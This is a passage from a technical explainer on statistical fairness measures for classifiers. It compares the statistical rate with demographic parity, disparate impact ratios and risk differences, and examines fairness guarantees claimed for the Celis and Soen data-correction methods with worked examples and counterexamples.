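| Representation rate ≥ ρ, and representation rate within the accepted ≥ α | Statistical rate for acceptance ≥ αρ | 0.64 |
| Representation rate ≥ ρ, and statistical rate for acceptance ≥ σ | Representation rate within the accepted ≥ ρσ | 0.64 |
| Odds ratio ≥ τ, two outcomes | Statistical rate ≥ τ for both outcomes, whatever the pool | 0.8 |
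| Statistical rate ≥ τ, and no selection rate above *p* | Odds ratio ≥ τ(1 − *p*)/(1 − τ*p*) | 0.762 if *p* = 20% |
| Representation rate within every outcome ≥ τ | Statistical rate ≥ τ², and representation rate ≥ τ | 0.64, and 0.8 |
| Joint representation rate ≥ τ (Lemma 8) | Statistical rate ≥ τ² | 0.64 |
| Joint representation rate ≥ τ, *k* outcomes (sharp bound) | Statistical rate ≥ τ(1 + (*k* − 1)τ)/(*k* − 1 + τ) | 0.8 if *k* = 2, 0.743 if *k* = 3 |
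| Statistical rate ≥ τ across all combinations of several attributes | Statistical rate ≥ τ for each attribute | 0.8 |

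## How the statistical rate compares with demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio

Few papers on fair classifiers use the term "statistical rate". Most report demographic parity or the disparate impact ratio, which compare the same selection rates in slightly different ways. These differences can change whether the same applicant data passes or fails a fairness test.

### One comparison under several names

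A classifier satisfies demographic parity when its statistical rate for the positive outcome is 1, and a lower rate shows how far it falls short. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call this condition "independence" because the decision is then statistically independent of the group. They list "statistical parity", "group fairness" and "disparate impact" as other names for it.

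The disparate impact ratio comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), which generalizes from the 80% rule in American employment practice. The ratio is the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's. For two groups and the positive outcome, it equals the statistical rate whenever the minority has the lower selection rate. At the firm both are 0.8, which is the rule's threshold. A ratio of exactly 0.8 is disparate impact under the paper's first definition but not under its later restatement. The firm also meets a minimum statistical rate of 0.8. The ratio's name is misleading, because a low ratio does not establish disparate impact in law, as *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues.

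The disparate impact ratio and the statistical rate differ when the minority has the higher selection rate. If the firm accepted 25% of women and 20% of men, the disparate impact ratio would be 1.25 and the statistical rate 0.8. The p-rule described earlier removes this difference. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, call it the p%-rule and require the smaller of the ratio and its inverse to be at least *p*/100. For two groups, the 80%-rule therefore requires a statistical rate of at least 0.8 for the positive outcome, and the 100%-rule is demographic parity.

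Because the statistical rate takes the smaller ratio, a value of 0.8 doesn't show which group is behind. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation across eight applications, always divides the two groups' rates in the same order, so its ratio can be above or below 1. In its law school data, the outcome is passing the bar exam, and a ratio below 0.8 is bad for minority applicants. In its two lending datasets, the classifier predicts default, so a ratio above 1 is the bad sign there.

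With three or more groups, Feldman and colleagues compare each group only with a "default" group, usually the majority. Suppose the default group has a selection rate of 20% and two other groups have rates of 24% and 17%. Their ratios to the default group are 1.2 and 0.85, so neither comparison shows disparate impact. The statistical rate also compares the other two groups with each other, and their ratio is only 17/24, or about 0.71.

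### Ratio and difference

Much of the literature subtracts selection rates instead of dividing them. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) describes this "risk difference" as the usual way to quantify demographic parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) allows parity "up to bias ε", where the bias is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups' outcome probabilities. With only two outcomes, this bias is the gap in selection rates.

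Let *q*_H be the higher selection rate, *q*_L the lower one and σ = *q*_L/*q*_H the statistical rate for acceptance. Then

$$q_H-q_L=q_H(1-\sigma).$$

The firm's gap is 0.20 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Converting between the ratio and the gap requires the higher selection rate, and the results vary widely with it.

| Selection rates | Gap | Statistical rate, acceptance | Statistical rate, rejection |
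|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 20% and 16% (the firm) | 4 points | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 90% and 72% | 18 points | 0.80 | 0.36 |

In the first row, members of one group have half the other group's chance of acceptance, yet the gap is only one percentage point. In the last row, the acceptance ratio is the same as the firm's, but the gap is 18 points and members of one group are rejected 2.8 times as often (28% against 10%). A difference hides relative disadvantage when the outcome is rare, and a ratio hides a large absolute gap when the outcome is common. The difference is convenient because it is the same for acceptance and rejection, so the analyst need not choose between them.

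Thresholds for the two measures therefore conflict. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but describes this as a research convention, not a legal standard. Zhang and colleagues give 0.05 as an example, which they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. By the conversion formula, a maximum difference of 0.1 and a minimum ratio of 0.8 coincide only when the higher selection rate is 50%. The ratio test is stricter when that rate is below 50%, and the difference test is stricter when it is above. An employer that accepts fewer than 10% of every group will always pass the 0.1 test, even if it accepts nobody from one group.

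An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice between a difference and a ratio can matter. At a university, 51 of 100 male applicants and 48 of 100 female applicants have a high grade average. A classifier that uses only grades, without randomizing, can admit everyone, nobody, the high scorers or the low scorers. The admission rates for men and women never differ by more than three percentage points, so every such classifier satisfies demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.05. They would all still satisfy it if only four men and one woman had high grades, but admitting the high scorers would then give a statistical rate of 0.25.

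A minimum ratio does limit the difference. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap cannot exceed 1 minus the smallest ratio over all outcomes, which allows at most 20 points if every ratio is at least 0.8. With two outcomes the limit is tighter. Suppose both statistical rates are at least τ and call the gap *d*. The conversion formula gives *d* ≤ (1 − τ)*q*_H for acceptance and *d* ≤ (1 − τ)(1 − *q*_L) for rejection. Adding the two inequalities gives 2*d* ≤ (1 − τ)(1 + *d*), and so

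$$d\le\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

When the statistical rate compares both selection and rejection rates, a value of at least τ = 0.8 limits the gap between two groups' selection rates to 11.1 percentage points, which occurs at 55.6% and 44.4%. A small gap does not guarantee a high statistical rate, since selection rates of 1% and 0% differ by one point but have a ratio of 0.

The difference is also a poor measure of the make-up of those accepted. In Proposition 3.1, Dwork and colleagues state that if the difference is at most ε, the two groups' shares of the people who received an outcome also differ by at most ε. The first row of the table, where the difference is 0.01, is a counterexample. If each group has 1,000 members, 20 of the 30 people accepted (67%) come from one group and 10 (33%) from the other.

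Feldman and colleagues reach a related result by asking how well someone could guess a person's group from the decision alone. Suppose an observer guesses "man" for everyone the firm accepted and "woman" for everyone it rejected. The guess is wrong for 80% of men and 16% of women, an average of 48%, which is barely better than the 50% expected from chance. This average, called the balanced error rate, is always one half minus half the gap in selection rates. At a ratio of 0.8 it equals 1/2 − β/8, where β is the minority's selection rate. As β falls towards zero, the error approaches 50% and this method can barely detect the disparity, even though the ratio is still 0.8.

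Recent papers disagree about which measure to prefer. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for the ratio because a difference ignores the baseline risk, and so under-penalizes disparities in rare outcomes, and because regulators already set limits as ratios. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates fairness from incomplete records, uses both measures and warns that small shifts in the probabilities can change the ratio a lot. One more percentage point for the disadvantaged group would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 1 in the first row of the table, but only from 0.80 to 0.81 in the last. A hiring audit, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), also uses both, along with a third measure that takes the true label into account. Publishing the selection rates would be better than reporting both measures, since readers could then calculate either measure for either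 outcome.

### Discrimination control

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, developed a method that alters a dataset's records before anyone trains a classifier on them. To limit unequal outcomes, they use a relative difference. If *p* and *q* are two groups' probabilities of the same outcome, they require

$$\left|\frac{p}{q}-1\right|\le\varepsilon$$

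for both outcomes and for every pair of groups in both orders. Soen and colleagues call this measure "discrimination control".

The left-hand side is largest when the higher probability is the numerator, where it equals 1/σ − 1. The condition therefore requires a statistical rate of at least 1/(1 + ε) for each outcome. An ε of 0.25 gives a minimum of 0.8, and an ε of 0.2 gives a minimum of 0.833. The definition of ε matters, because Barocas and colleagues write the relaxed condition as a ratio of at least 1 − ε, so a minimum of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.2.

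The firm scores 0.25 for acceptance and 0.05 for rejection, so it meets a limit of 0.25. An employer with selection rates of 90% and 72% also scores 0.25 for acceptance, but it scores 1.8 for rejection, far above the limit. Checking both outcomes reveals a disparity that the disparate impact ratio misses.

Lemma 9 of the 2020 preprint by Soen and colleagues limits the relative gap measured by Calmon and colleagues. If the joint representation rate is at least τ, the gap is at most (1 − τ²)/τ², which is 0.5625 at τ = 0.8. This limit comes from substituting τ², the lower bound from Lemma 8, for the statistical rate σ in 1/σ − 1. With two outcomes, however, the sharp lower bound on the statistical rate is τ, so the limit falls to 1/τ − 1, or 0.25 at τ = 0.8. Calmon and colleagues consider only binary outcomes, so 0.25 is the right figure in the setting for which they designed the measure. The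 limit in Lemma 9 is more than twice the largest relative gap that can occur there.

Calmon and colleagues also offer a version that compares each group with a target probability instead of with the other groups. In some of their experiments, the target was the overall frequency of the outcome in the original data. They acknowledge that this choice could perpetuate bias already in the dataset, and they consider finding a fairer target a largely open problem.

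### Why group sizes drop out

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who are accepted divided by its total number of members, so comparing selection rates ignores group size. The earlier pool of 990 men and 10 women has equal selection rates, so it scores perfectly on the gap in selection rates, the disparate impact ratio and discrimination control, and only its representation rate shows that women are scarce.

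Some related measures do change with group sizes when the selection rates differ. The target version of discrimination control compares the 16% selection rate for women in the firm's pool with the overall rate of 19.2%, which gives the women a score of 0.167. If half the pool were women and the selection rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be 18% and the women's score would improve to 0.111. Mutual information, which measures how much a decision reveals about a person's group, would instead rise from about 0.0012 bits to 0.0020 bits. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes parity by putting an upper limit on mutual information.

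Zafar and colleagues use another such measure in training, because the p%-rule is difficult to optimize directly. They limit the covariance between group membership and each person's signed distance from the classifier's decision boundary, the line separating "accept" from "reject". With two groups, this covariance is the difference between the groups' average distances multiplied by the product of their shares of the pool. That product is 0.25 in a balanced pool but 0.0099 in a pool with 1% women, so the same limit allows a difference in average distance about 25 times as large in the second pool.

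None of these measures can replace the representation rate, because each gives a perfect score when the groups receive favorable outcomes at the same rate, even if one group is very small. Feldman and colleagues note that their definition of disparate impact uses only the dataset at hand, not a "broader sample universe". If a firm's advertisements discouraged most women from applying, its applicant pool would include fewer women, but its disparate impact ratio could still be 1.

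### The base-rate objection

The main objection to demographic parity is that it rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ between groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes this argument using loans as an example. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the people who would repay, so its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate. Its statistical rate therefore equals that of the labels.

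In the earlier example of a hypothetical bank, 33% of experienced applicants and 10% of young ones repaid on time, so the statistical rate is 0.3. To reach demographic parity with the fewest mistakes, the bank would keep accepting the 2,000 experienced applicants who repay and raise the young group's selection rate to 33%. It would then accept about 667 of the 2,000 young applicants, including about 467 who would not repay. A minimum statistical rate of 0.8 would still require the bank to accept about 333 young applicants who would not repay.

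In general, even with perfect knowledge of the labels, parity between two groups forces an error rate equal to the smaller group's share of the pool times the gap in base rates. For the bank, that is 0.25 × 0.233, or 5.8% of applicants. So group sizes affect the error rate that parity forces, but not the measure itself.

Exact parity can also make useful information unusable. Zamani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any output that is independent of the group must also be independent of the data. Zhang and colleagues' admissions figures meet these conditions. Suppose a university admits high scorers with probability *a* and low scorers with probability *b*, without considering sex. Parity requires 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* = 0.48*a* + 0.52*b*, which holds only if *a* = *b*. The university would have to admit students by lottery, whereas a tolerance of 0.05 would let it use scores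 freely. This is a strong reason to allow some tolerance, but it does not determine how much.

*Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) criticizes the disparate impact ratio for lacking "situational context", since the ratio is the same whether an employment test measures the ability to do the job or something irrelevant. The paper proposes an alternative called the Objective Fairness Index.

### Parity through bad choices

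Parity fixes how many members of each group an employer accepts, but not which ones. Dwork and colleagues give three examples of how this can go wrong:

- In one group the most talented students go into engineering, while in the other they go into finance. An organization that looks for talent among finance students meets parity but picks the wrong members of the first group.
- An employer deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group, so that their poor performance will seem to justify discrimination later.
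- An advertiser shows an advertisement equally often to both groups, but picks people likely to be interested in one group and people unlikely to be interested in the other.

Hardt and colleagues point out that the same pattern can arise without bad intentions, when a classifier has little training data for one group. A low representation rate is therefore a warning sign even where parity holds. Suppose 30% of the firm's men and 30% of its women are qualified, or 240 men and 60 women. The firm knows how to assess men and accepts 160 qualified ones. It doesn't know how to assess women, so it accepts 40 at random, of whom about 12 are qualified. Both selection rates are 20%, so the statistical rate is 1, but about 28 of the 40 women are unqualified. Barocas and colleagues warn that such hiring gives a group a bad track record.

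Hardt and colleagues propose "equal opportunity" instead. It requires equal selection rates among people whose true label is positive:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,Z=z_i]=\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,Z=z_j].$$

The probability on each side is the group's true positive rate. At the firm it is 160/240, or 67%, for men and 12/60, or 20%, for women, so the firm fails the condition despite its perfect statistical rate. A perfect classifier always passes because it accepts every qualified person in every group. A stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal selection rates among people whose true label is negative. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) states both conditions for any number of groups.

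Conditional statistical parity is a compromise that requires equal selection rates among people who share some legitimate characteristic, such as level of education. The result depends on the characteristic chosen. Barocas and colleagues warn that an employer could discriminate by demanding more education than a job needs, and that comparing selection rates within education levels would then conceal the discrimination.

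### When the labels are biased

Equal opportunity and the base-rate objection both rely on the true labels. If those labels reflect past prejudice, a classifier that matches them perfectly reproduces it. Suppose that 20% of the firm's men and 20% of its women were suitable for the job, but earlier managers accepted 20% of the men and only 16% of the women. A classifier that matched the managers' decisions exactly would satisfy equal opportunity as measured on those decisions, yet have a statistical rate of 0.8. Feldman and colleagues observe that lower accuracy may be desirable when the accuracy came from discriminatory decisions.

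Zafar and colleagues recommend proportional outcomes when historical decisions are biased, but say they can be misleading when reliable labels show which decisions were right. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) draws the same distinction. On this view, the objection to proportional outcomes is stronger for a bank that can check repayment than for an employer whose labels are old hiring decisions. But demanding exact parity in place of biased labels assumes that the unbiased base rates would be equal, and bias in the labels alone doesn't establish that.

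Biased labels can also affect a classifier that satisfies demographic parity. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Liao and Naghizadeh that equalized odds and equal false positive rates are more robust to label bias than demographic parity or equal true positive rates. Calculating a statistical rate for predictions requires no true labels, but a classifier trained to satisfy parity still uses labels to learn whom to accept within each group. If earlier managers undervalued women who had taken career breaks, the classifier could accept enough women to satisfy parity but still reject those with career breaks.

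## Guarantees proved for corrected data and for classifiers trained on it

Developers can try to repair unequal records before training a classifier on them. Two published methods do this while controlling both the representation rate and the statistical rate, and each comes with a theorem about the corrected data. Neither theorem covers a classifier trained on that data, so a guarantee for the classifier requires a separate argument about its errors.

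### The maximum-entropy method

The 2020 method of Celis and colleagues produces a probability distribution over every possible combination of attributes, and a developer can draw artificial records from it. The method treats each attribute as a yes-or-no question, so 40 attributes have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

The method begins by reweighting the existing records. Code the two groups as 0 and 1. Let *n*(*y*) be the number of records with outcome *y*, and *n*(*y*, *z*) the number of those that belong to group *z*. The weight of each record is

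$$\frac{n(y)}{n(y,1)}\ \text{ in group 1},\qquad \frac{\tau\,n(y)}{n(y,0)}\ \text{ in group 0}.$$

For each outcome *y*, the weights add up to *n*(*y*) in group 1 and τ*n*(*y*) in group 0. Group 0 is therefore τ times the size of group 1 within every outcome, and both groups have the selection rate of the original pool. The weighted data thus have a representation rate of τ and a statistical rate of 1, which is Lemma 7.2 of the paper. Celis and colleagues introduce τ as the statistical rate that the weights will satisfy, but in this step it sets the relative sizes of the groups.

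If the firm with 1,000 applicants codes women as 0 and sets τ to 0.8, each of the 32 accepted women has a weight of 4.8 and each of the 160 accepted men a weight of 1.2. The total weight is 800 for women and 1,000 for men, and accepted applicants make up 19.2% of each total. If the firm coded men as 0 instead, men would be the smaller group by weight.

Reweighting gives no probability to combinations of attributes that nobody in the dataset has. To fill these gaps, the method mixes the weighted data with the uniform distribution, which gives every possible combination the same probability. A number *C* between 0 and 1 sets the uniform distribution's share of the mixture. Celis and colleagues use *C* = 0.5 in their main tests and describe the choice as arbitrary.

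The user then chooses each attribute's average in the final distribution. Setting the average for sex to 0.5 makes the groups equal in size, so this choice directly controls the representation rate. The other averages can come from the original or the reweighted data.

Many distributions have the chosen averages. The method picks the one closest to the mixture, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If *q* is the mixture, it finds the distribution *p* with the right averages that minimizes

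$$\sum_{\alpha} p(\alpha)\log\frac{p(\alpha)}{q(\alpha)},$$

where α runs over all possible combinations. The solution has a simple form. It multiplies a combination's probability in the mixture by one factor for each attribute whose value is 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With 40 attributes, a computer needs to find only 40 factors instead of a trillion probabilities. Celis and colleagues prove that it can do so in a time that grows polynomially with the number of attributes.

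The next table shows the firm's data at each step of the method, with τ = 1 and *C* = 0.5. It uses only two attributes, sex and acceptance.

| | Original | Reweighted | Mixed | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Rejected men | 0.640 | 0.404 | 0.327 | 0.404 |
| Accepted women | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Rejected women | 0.168 | 0.404 | 0.327 | 0.404 |
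| Representation rate | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Statistical rate, acceptance | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mixing raises the acceptance rate from 19.2% to 34.6%, because half the people in the uniform distribution are accepted. The last step brings the rate back down. Here the final distribution is the same as the reweighted one, so the last two steps have no net effect. They matter when a dataset has many attributes and most combinations are missing.

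### How mixing can break parity

In the table, mixing two distributions that each have equal selection rates across groups gives another with equal rates, because each group makes up the same share of both original distributions. If the shares differ, mixing can make the rates unequal.

Suppose that reweighting with τ = 0.5 leaves one group with a third of the pool and the other with two-thirds, and that 10% of each group are positive. The statistical rate is 1. In the uniform distribution each group has half the pool, and half its members are positive. Mix the two distributions in equal parts:

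| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mixture | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Positives, as a share of the mixture | 0.142 | 0.158 |
| Selection rate | 34.0% | 27.1% |

The statistical rate falls to 0.271 / 0.340, or about 0.80. The uniform distribution supplies 60% of the smaller group and 43% of the larger one, so it pulls the smaller group's selection rate further towards 50%.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper guarantees that the mixture has a statistical rate of at least τ, which is 0.5 in this example. No higher guarantee is possible in general. For example, if only one person in 100,000 were positive in each group and the uniform share were 1%, the statistical rate would be about 0.50. With τ = 1, the setting in the paper's main tests, the groups are equal before mixing and remain equal afterward.

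### What Theorem 4.5 guarantees

The last step can also change the statistical rate. A factor for an attribute such as age affects men and women differently if their ages differ. Theorem 4.5 limits the damage. It requires group 1's share of the final distribution to be between 1/2 and 1/(1 + τ), which makes the representation rate at least τ. The statistical rate for outcome *y* is then at least

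$$\tau'=\tau-\frac{4\delta(1+\tau)}{C+4\delta}.$$

Here δ measures how far the last step moved the distribution. It is the larger of the two groups' absolute changes in the joint probability of group and outcome *y* between the mixture and the final distribution. The uniform share *C* appears because it gives each of the four cells a probability of at least *C*/4 in the mixture, which limits how much a change of δ can alter the ratio between cells.

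Celis and colleagues calculate a guaranteed statistical rate of 0.85 for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute, and of 0.23 for Adult, a census dataset whose label records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their settings, τ = 1 and *C* = 0.5, imply that δ was about 0.010 for COMPAS and 0.078 for Adult. The statistical rates they measured were close to 1 for both datasets, so the guarantee for Adult was far below the measured rate.

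The firm's table shows how this can happen. The final step lowers the joint probability of acceptance from 0.173 to 0.096 for each sex, so δ is 0.077. The theorem guarantees

$$1-\frac{4\times0.077\times2}{0.5+4\times0.077}\approx0.24,$$

but the true statistical rate is 1. The step cut men's and women's acceptances equally, whereas δ records only the size of the cut. A different *C* would not help, since δ grows in proportion to it here. In this two-attribute case with τ = 1, the guarantee always equals the odds of the rarer outcome (192/808 at the firm), so it is weakest when that outcome is rare.

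The guarantee falls to zero once δ reaches τ*C*/4, which is 0.125 in the paper's settings. With those settings, a guarantee of 0.8 requires δ to be at most about 0.014.

A developer also can't know δ before running the method, because computing it requires the joint probability of the outcome with each group in the final distribution. Those probabilities, together with the group shares the user has already set, give the exact statistical rate. The theorem therefore shows what could lower the rate, but anyone who can calculate its bound can already calculate the rate itself. In their 2020 preprint, Soen and colleagues criticized this dependence on the data and offered their own method as an alternative.

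### The boosting method

Boosting combines many simple classifiers into a stronger model. In *Fair Densities* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2023), Soen and colleagues start with a fair but inaccurate distribution and use boosting to move it towards the real data, in steps small enough to preserve most of the fairness.

The user chooses a starting statistical rate σ₀ and a lower minimum τ. The method makes the groups equal in size, then raises any selection rate below σ₀ times the highest. With σ₀ = 1, the firm's starting distribution would be half women, with a selection rate of 20% for both sexes. If a lower positive rate seems more appropriate, the user can reduce the higher rates instead. Within each combination of group and outcome, the method takes the remaining attributes from the data.

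In each round, a simple classifier then learns to tell real records from records drawn from the current distribution. It gives a score between −*B* and *B*, with higher scores for records that look more real. The method multiplies the probability of each record by *e* raised to the power of its score times a step size, and rescales. In round *t* the step size is

$$\vartheta_t=\frac{\log(\sigma_0/\tau)}{2^{t+1}B}.$$

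Each step is half the size of the one before, so their total effect stays limited however many rounds there are. For σ₀ = 1 and τ = 0.8, the first round can raise a record's weight by at most 5.7%. All the rounds together can multiply the weight, before rescaling, by a factor between 0.894 and 1.118.

Theorem 3.2 guarantees that, after any number of rounds, the statistical rate exceeds τ and the representation rate exceeds √(τ/σ₀) times its starting value. If the groups started equal and σ₀ = 1, the bound on the representation rate is √τ, which is 0.894 for τ = 0.8.

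These guarantees depend on how the method builds the distribution. The method starts with equal groups and limits how far each record's weight can move, so the representation rate cannot fall far. A dataset from another source could have a statistical rate of 0.8 and a representation rate of 0.01.

#### A gap in the proof of Theorem 3.2

The published proof works for one round but not for more. When the groups start equal and σ₀ = 1, its steps imply that the representation rate after *T* rounds is at least τ^(1 − 2^(−*T*)). The exponent is 1/2 after one round, which gives √τ, but it approaches 1 as the rounds continue. The proof uses 1/2 for every round, which overstates the guarantee because τ is less than 1 and a larger exponent gives a smaller number. The part on the statistical rate has the same error, replacing an exponent that approaches 2 with 1.

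The theorem also fails, because it does not restrict which records the classifiers may mark as unrealistic. Suppose every classifier gives all women the lowest score and all men the highest. This might happen at the firm, where the real pool has far fewer women than the starting distribution. With τ = 0.8, the representation rate is 0.894 after one round and 0.846 after two, and approaches 0.8 with more rounds.

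In an example for the statistical rate, women and men form equal groups, each with a 20% selection rate. Every classifier gives the lowest score to accepted women and rejected men, and the highest to everyone else. After two rounds the statistical rate is about 0.77, below the guaranteed 0.8. It then approaches 0.70, with selection rates of 16.7% for women and 23.8% for men.

The proof's steps do establish a statistical rate of at least τ²/σ₀ and a representation rate of at least τ/σ₀ times its starting value. For τ = 0.8, σ₀ = 1 and equal groups, these bounds are 0.64 and 0.8. The 2020 preprint used the same step sizes and claimed a representation rate of only τ, which is correct.

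In a test on police stops in Minneapolis, Soen and colleagues measured a representation rate of 0.847, although their theorem guaranteed more than 0.894. They attributed the shortfall to numerical approximation, but 0.847 is also consistent with the corrected bound.

Halving every step size restores both guarantees as Theorem 3.2 states them. When σ₀ = 1, a user can get the same effect by entering √τ in place of τ, so someone who wants a statistical rate above 0.8 would enter 0.894. But the final distribution then stays closer to its starting point and may fit the real data less well.

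Soen and colleagues also offer a version whose steps shrink more slowly. It can fit the data more closely, but its guarantee weakens with each round. After *T* rounds the guaranteed statistical rate is τ^(1 + log *T*), which is only 0.37 for τ = 0.8 and 32 rounds. The error in Theorem 3.2 does not affect this result.

### From fair labels to fair predictions

A guarantee about the labels in a dataset carries over to a classifier's predictions if the classifier is accurate enough in every group. Suppose the labels have statistical rate *s* for the positive outcome and the highest base rate of any group is *p*, so every group's base rate is between *sp* and *p*. Suppose also that the classifier misclassifies at most a share *e* of each group.

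A false positive adds one person to a group's predicted positives, and a false negative removes one. A group's selection rate can therefore differ from its base rate by at most *e*. The lowest selection rate is at least *sp* − *e* and the highest is at most *p* + *e*, so

$$\text{statistical rate of the predictions}\;\ge\;\frac{sp-e}{p+e}.$$

The classifier reaches this bound if it makes only false negatives in the group with the lowest base rate and only false positives in the group with the highest. For example, suppose 160 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men are qualified. A classifier that misses 20 qualified women and accepts 20 unqualified men selects 140 women and 220 men. It classifies 98% of each group correctly but lowers the statistical rate from 0.8 to 0.64.

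| Labels' statistical rate | Highest base rate | 2% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The bound requires a low error rate when positives are rare. Even if every group has the same base rate *p*, a guarantee of 0.8 requires an error rate of at most *p*/9 in each group, or about 2.2% when the base rate is 20%. An overall error rate of 2% is not enough, because the rate could still be 20% in a group that makes up a tenth of the pool.

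Few classifiers of people are this accurate. Those that Celis and colleagues trained on COMPAS were wrong about roughly a third of defendants, so the bound guarantees little for them, yet most of their statistical rates were high. This is possible because false positives and false negatives offset each other in a group's selection rate. If a classifier makes 150 errors of each kind in a group of 1,000 people, it is wrong about 30% of them, but the group's selection rate still equals its base rate. The *e* in the bound can therefore be replaced by the largest difference, in any group, between the share of members who are false positives and the share who are false negatives. A developer has to measure that difference, and the training data does not guarantee that it will be small.

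### Equal opportunity and Lemma 7

The 2020 preprint by Soen and colleagues offers a guarantee of a different kind. It concerns equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true positive rates. Lemma 7 supposes that the data have representation rate τ and that the classifier misses at most a share

$$\frac{\tau-\rho}{1+\tau}$$

of all true positives. It concludes that the lower of two groups' true positive rates is at least ρ times the higher. With equal groups, for instance, a classifier that missed at most 10% of true positives would have a ratio of at least 0.8.

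Lemma 7 is false. If it were true, the representation rate alone would be enough to make an accurate classifier fair. Suppose a pool has 500 men and 500 women, so that τ = 1, and its 200 true positives are 198 men and 2 women. A classifier accepts all 198 men and misses both women, who make up only 1% of the true positives. Lemma 7 then implies a ratio of at least 0.98. But the true positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women, so the ratio is 0.

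The mistake is in the first line of the proof, which expresses the overall true positive rate as an average of the two groups' rates. It weights the groups by their shares of the whole pool, 50% each, instead of their shares of the true positives, which here are 99% and 1%.

A correct version needs the representation rate within the true positives. Call it τ₊, and let ε be the share of true positives that the classifier misses. In the worst case, all the misses come from the group with fewer true positives. That group's share of the true positives is at least τ₊/(1 + τ₊), which gives

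$$\text{ratio of true positive rates}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\tau_+}{\tau_+}.$$

If the groups have equal numbers of true positives, a classifier that misses 10% of them is still guaranteed a ratio of 0.8. In the counterexample, τ₊ is 2/198 and the guarantee is exactly 0.

The two rates together are enough to apply Lemma 7. By the product identity, the representation rate within the true positives, τ₊, is at least the pool's representation rate times the labels' statistical rate. If both are at least 0.9, then τ₊ is at least 0.81, and a classifier that misses no more than 8.9% of true positives has an equal-opportunity ratio of at least 0.8. In the counterexample, the representation rate is perfect, but the labels' statistical rate is 0.01. Methods that correct both rates can therefore support a guarantee of equal opportunity that a method correcting only group sizes cannot.

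The lemma does not appear in the 2023 version. Soen and colleagues still call how fair data affects later models a "tantalizing question", but they answer it with earlier research and experiments instead of a general implication.

### When the best classifier is unfair

A classifier may be inaccurate because the available attributes do not show who is qualified. The best possible classifier may then treat the groups very differently, even when the data have a representation rate and a statistical rate of 1.

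Suppose a corrected dataset contains 500 men and 500 women. In each group, 200 people are qualified and 300 have a reference from a former employer.

| | Qualified, with a reference | Qualified, without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 of 300 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Women | 120 of 300 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

References help to identify qualified men but not qualified women. Among classifiers that use sex and references, the one that makes the fewest errors accepts only people who are more likely than not to be qualified. This classifier accepts the 300 men who have references and rejects all the women. The statistical rate of its predictions is 0, even though the labels are perfectly even between men and women.

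Work on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, warns about this kind of failure. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) calls datasets "naively fair" when they satisfy statistical parity but classifiers trained on them do not. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) suggests that a publisher can guarantee fairness in any later model by releasing a fair dataset, but adds that a dataset that only seems fair gives no such guarantee.

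*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, calls a distribution "ideal" if the lowest-cost classifier is exactly fair whatever the relative cost of false positives and false negatives. The definition covers both demographic parity and equal opportunity. On an ideal distribution, a developer who seeks only the lowest cost gets a fair classifier without giving up any accuracy.

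A person's score is the probability that they are qualified, given their sex and other attributes. The best classifier accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold that depends on the costs. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so for it to hold at every threshold, the scores must have the same distribution in both groups. In the example, 60% of men have a score of 0.6 and the rest have 0.1, while every woman has 0.4. If references were as informative for women as for men, the scores would match and the data distribution would be ideal.

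A group's average score is its base rate, so the labels of a distribution that is ideal for demographic parity always have a statistical rate of 1. The example shows that the converse is false. Group sizes don't affect the statistical rate, just as they don't affect demographic parity.

*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* looks for the ideal distribution closest to the original data in KL divergence. Finding it is intractable in general, but the paper gives efficient algorithms for some familiar families, including normal and log-normal distributions, and exact formulas in special cases. The guarantee is stronger than one about labels alone, but a developer can obtain it only when the data fit one of those families reasonably well.

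### Corrected data and real applicants

Every guarantee so far compares a classifier with labels from the same distribution. In practice, a developer trains the classifier on corrected data and uses it on real applicants, whose records are uncorrected.

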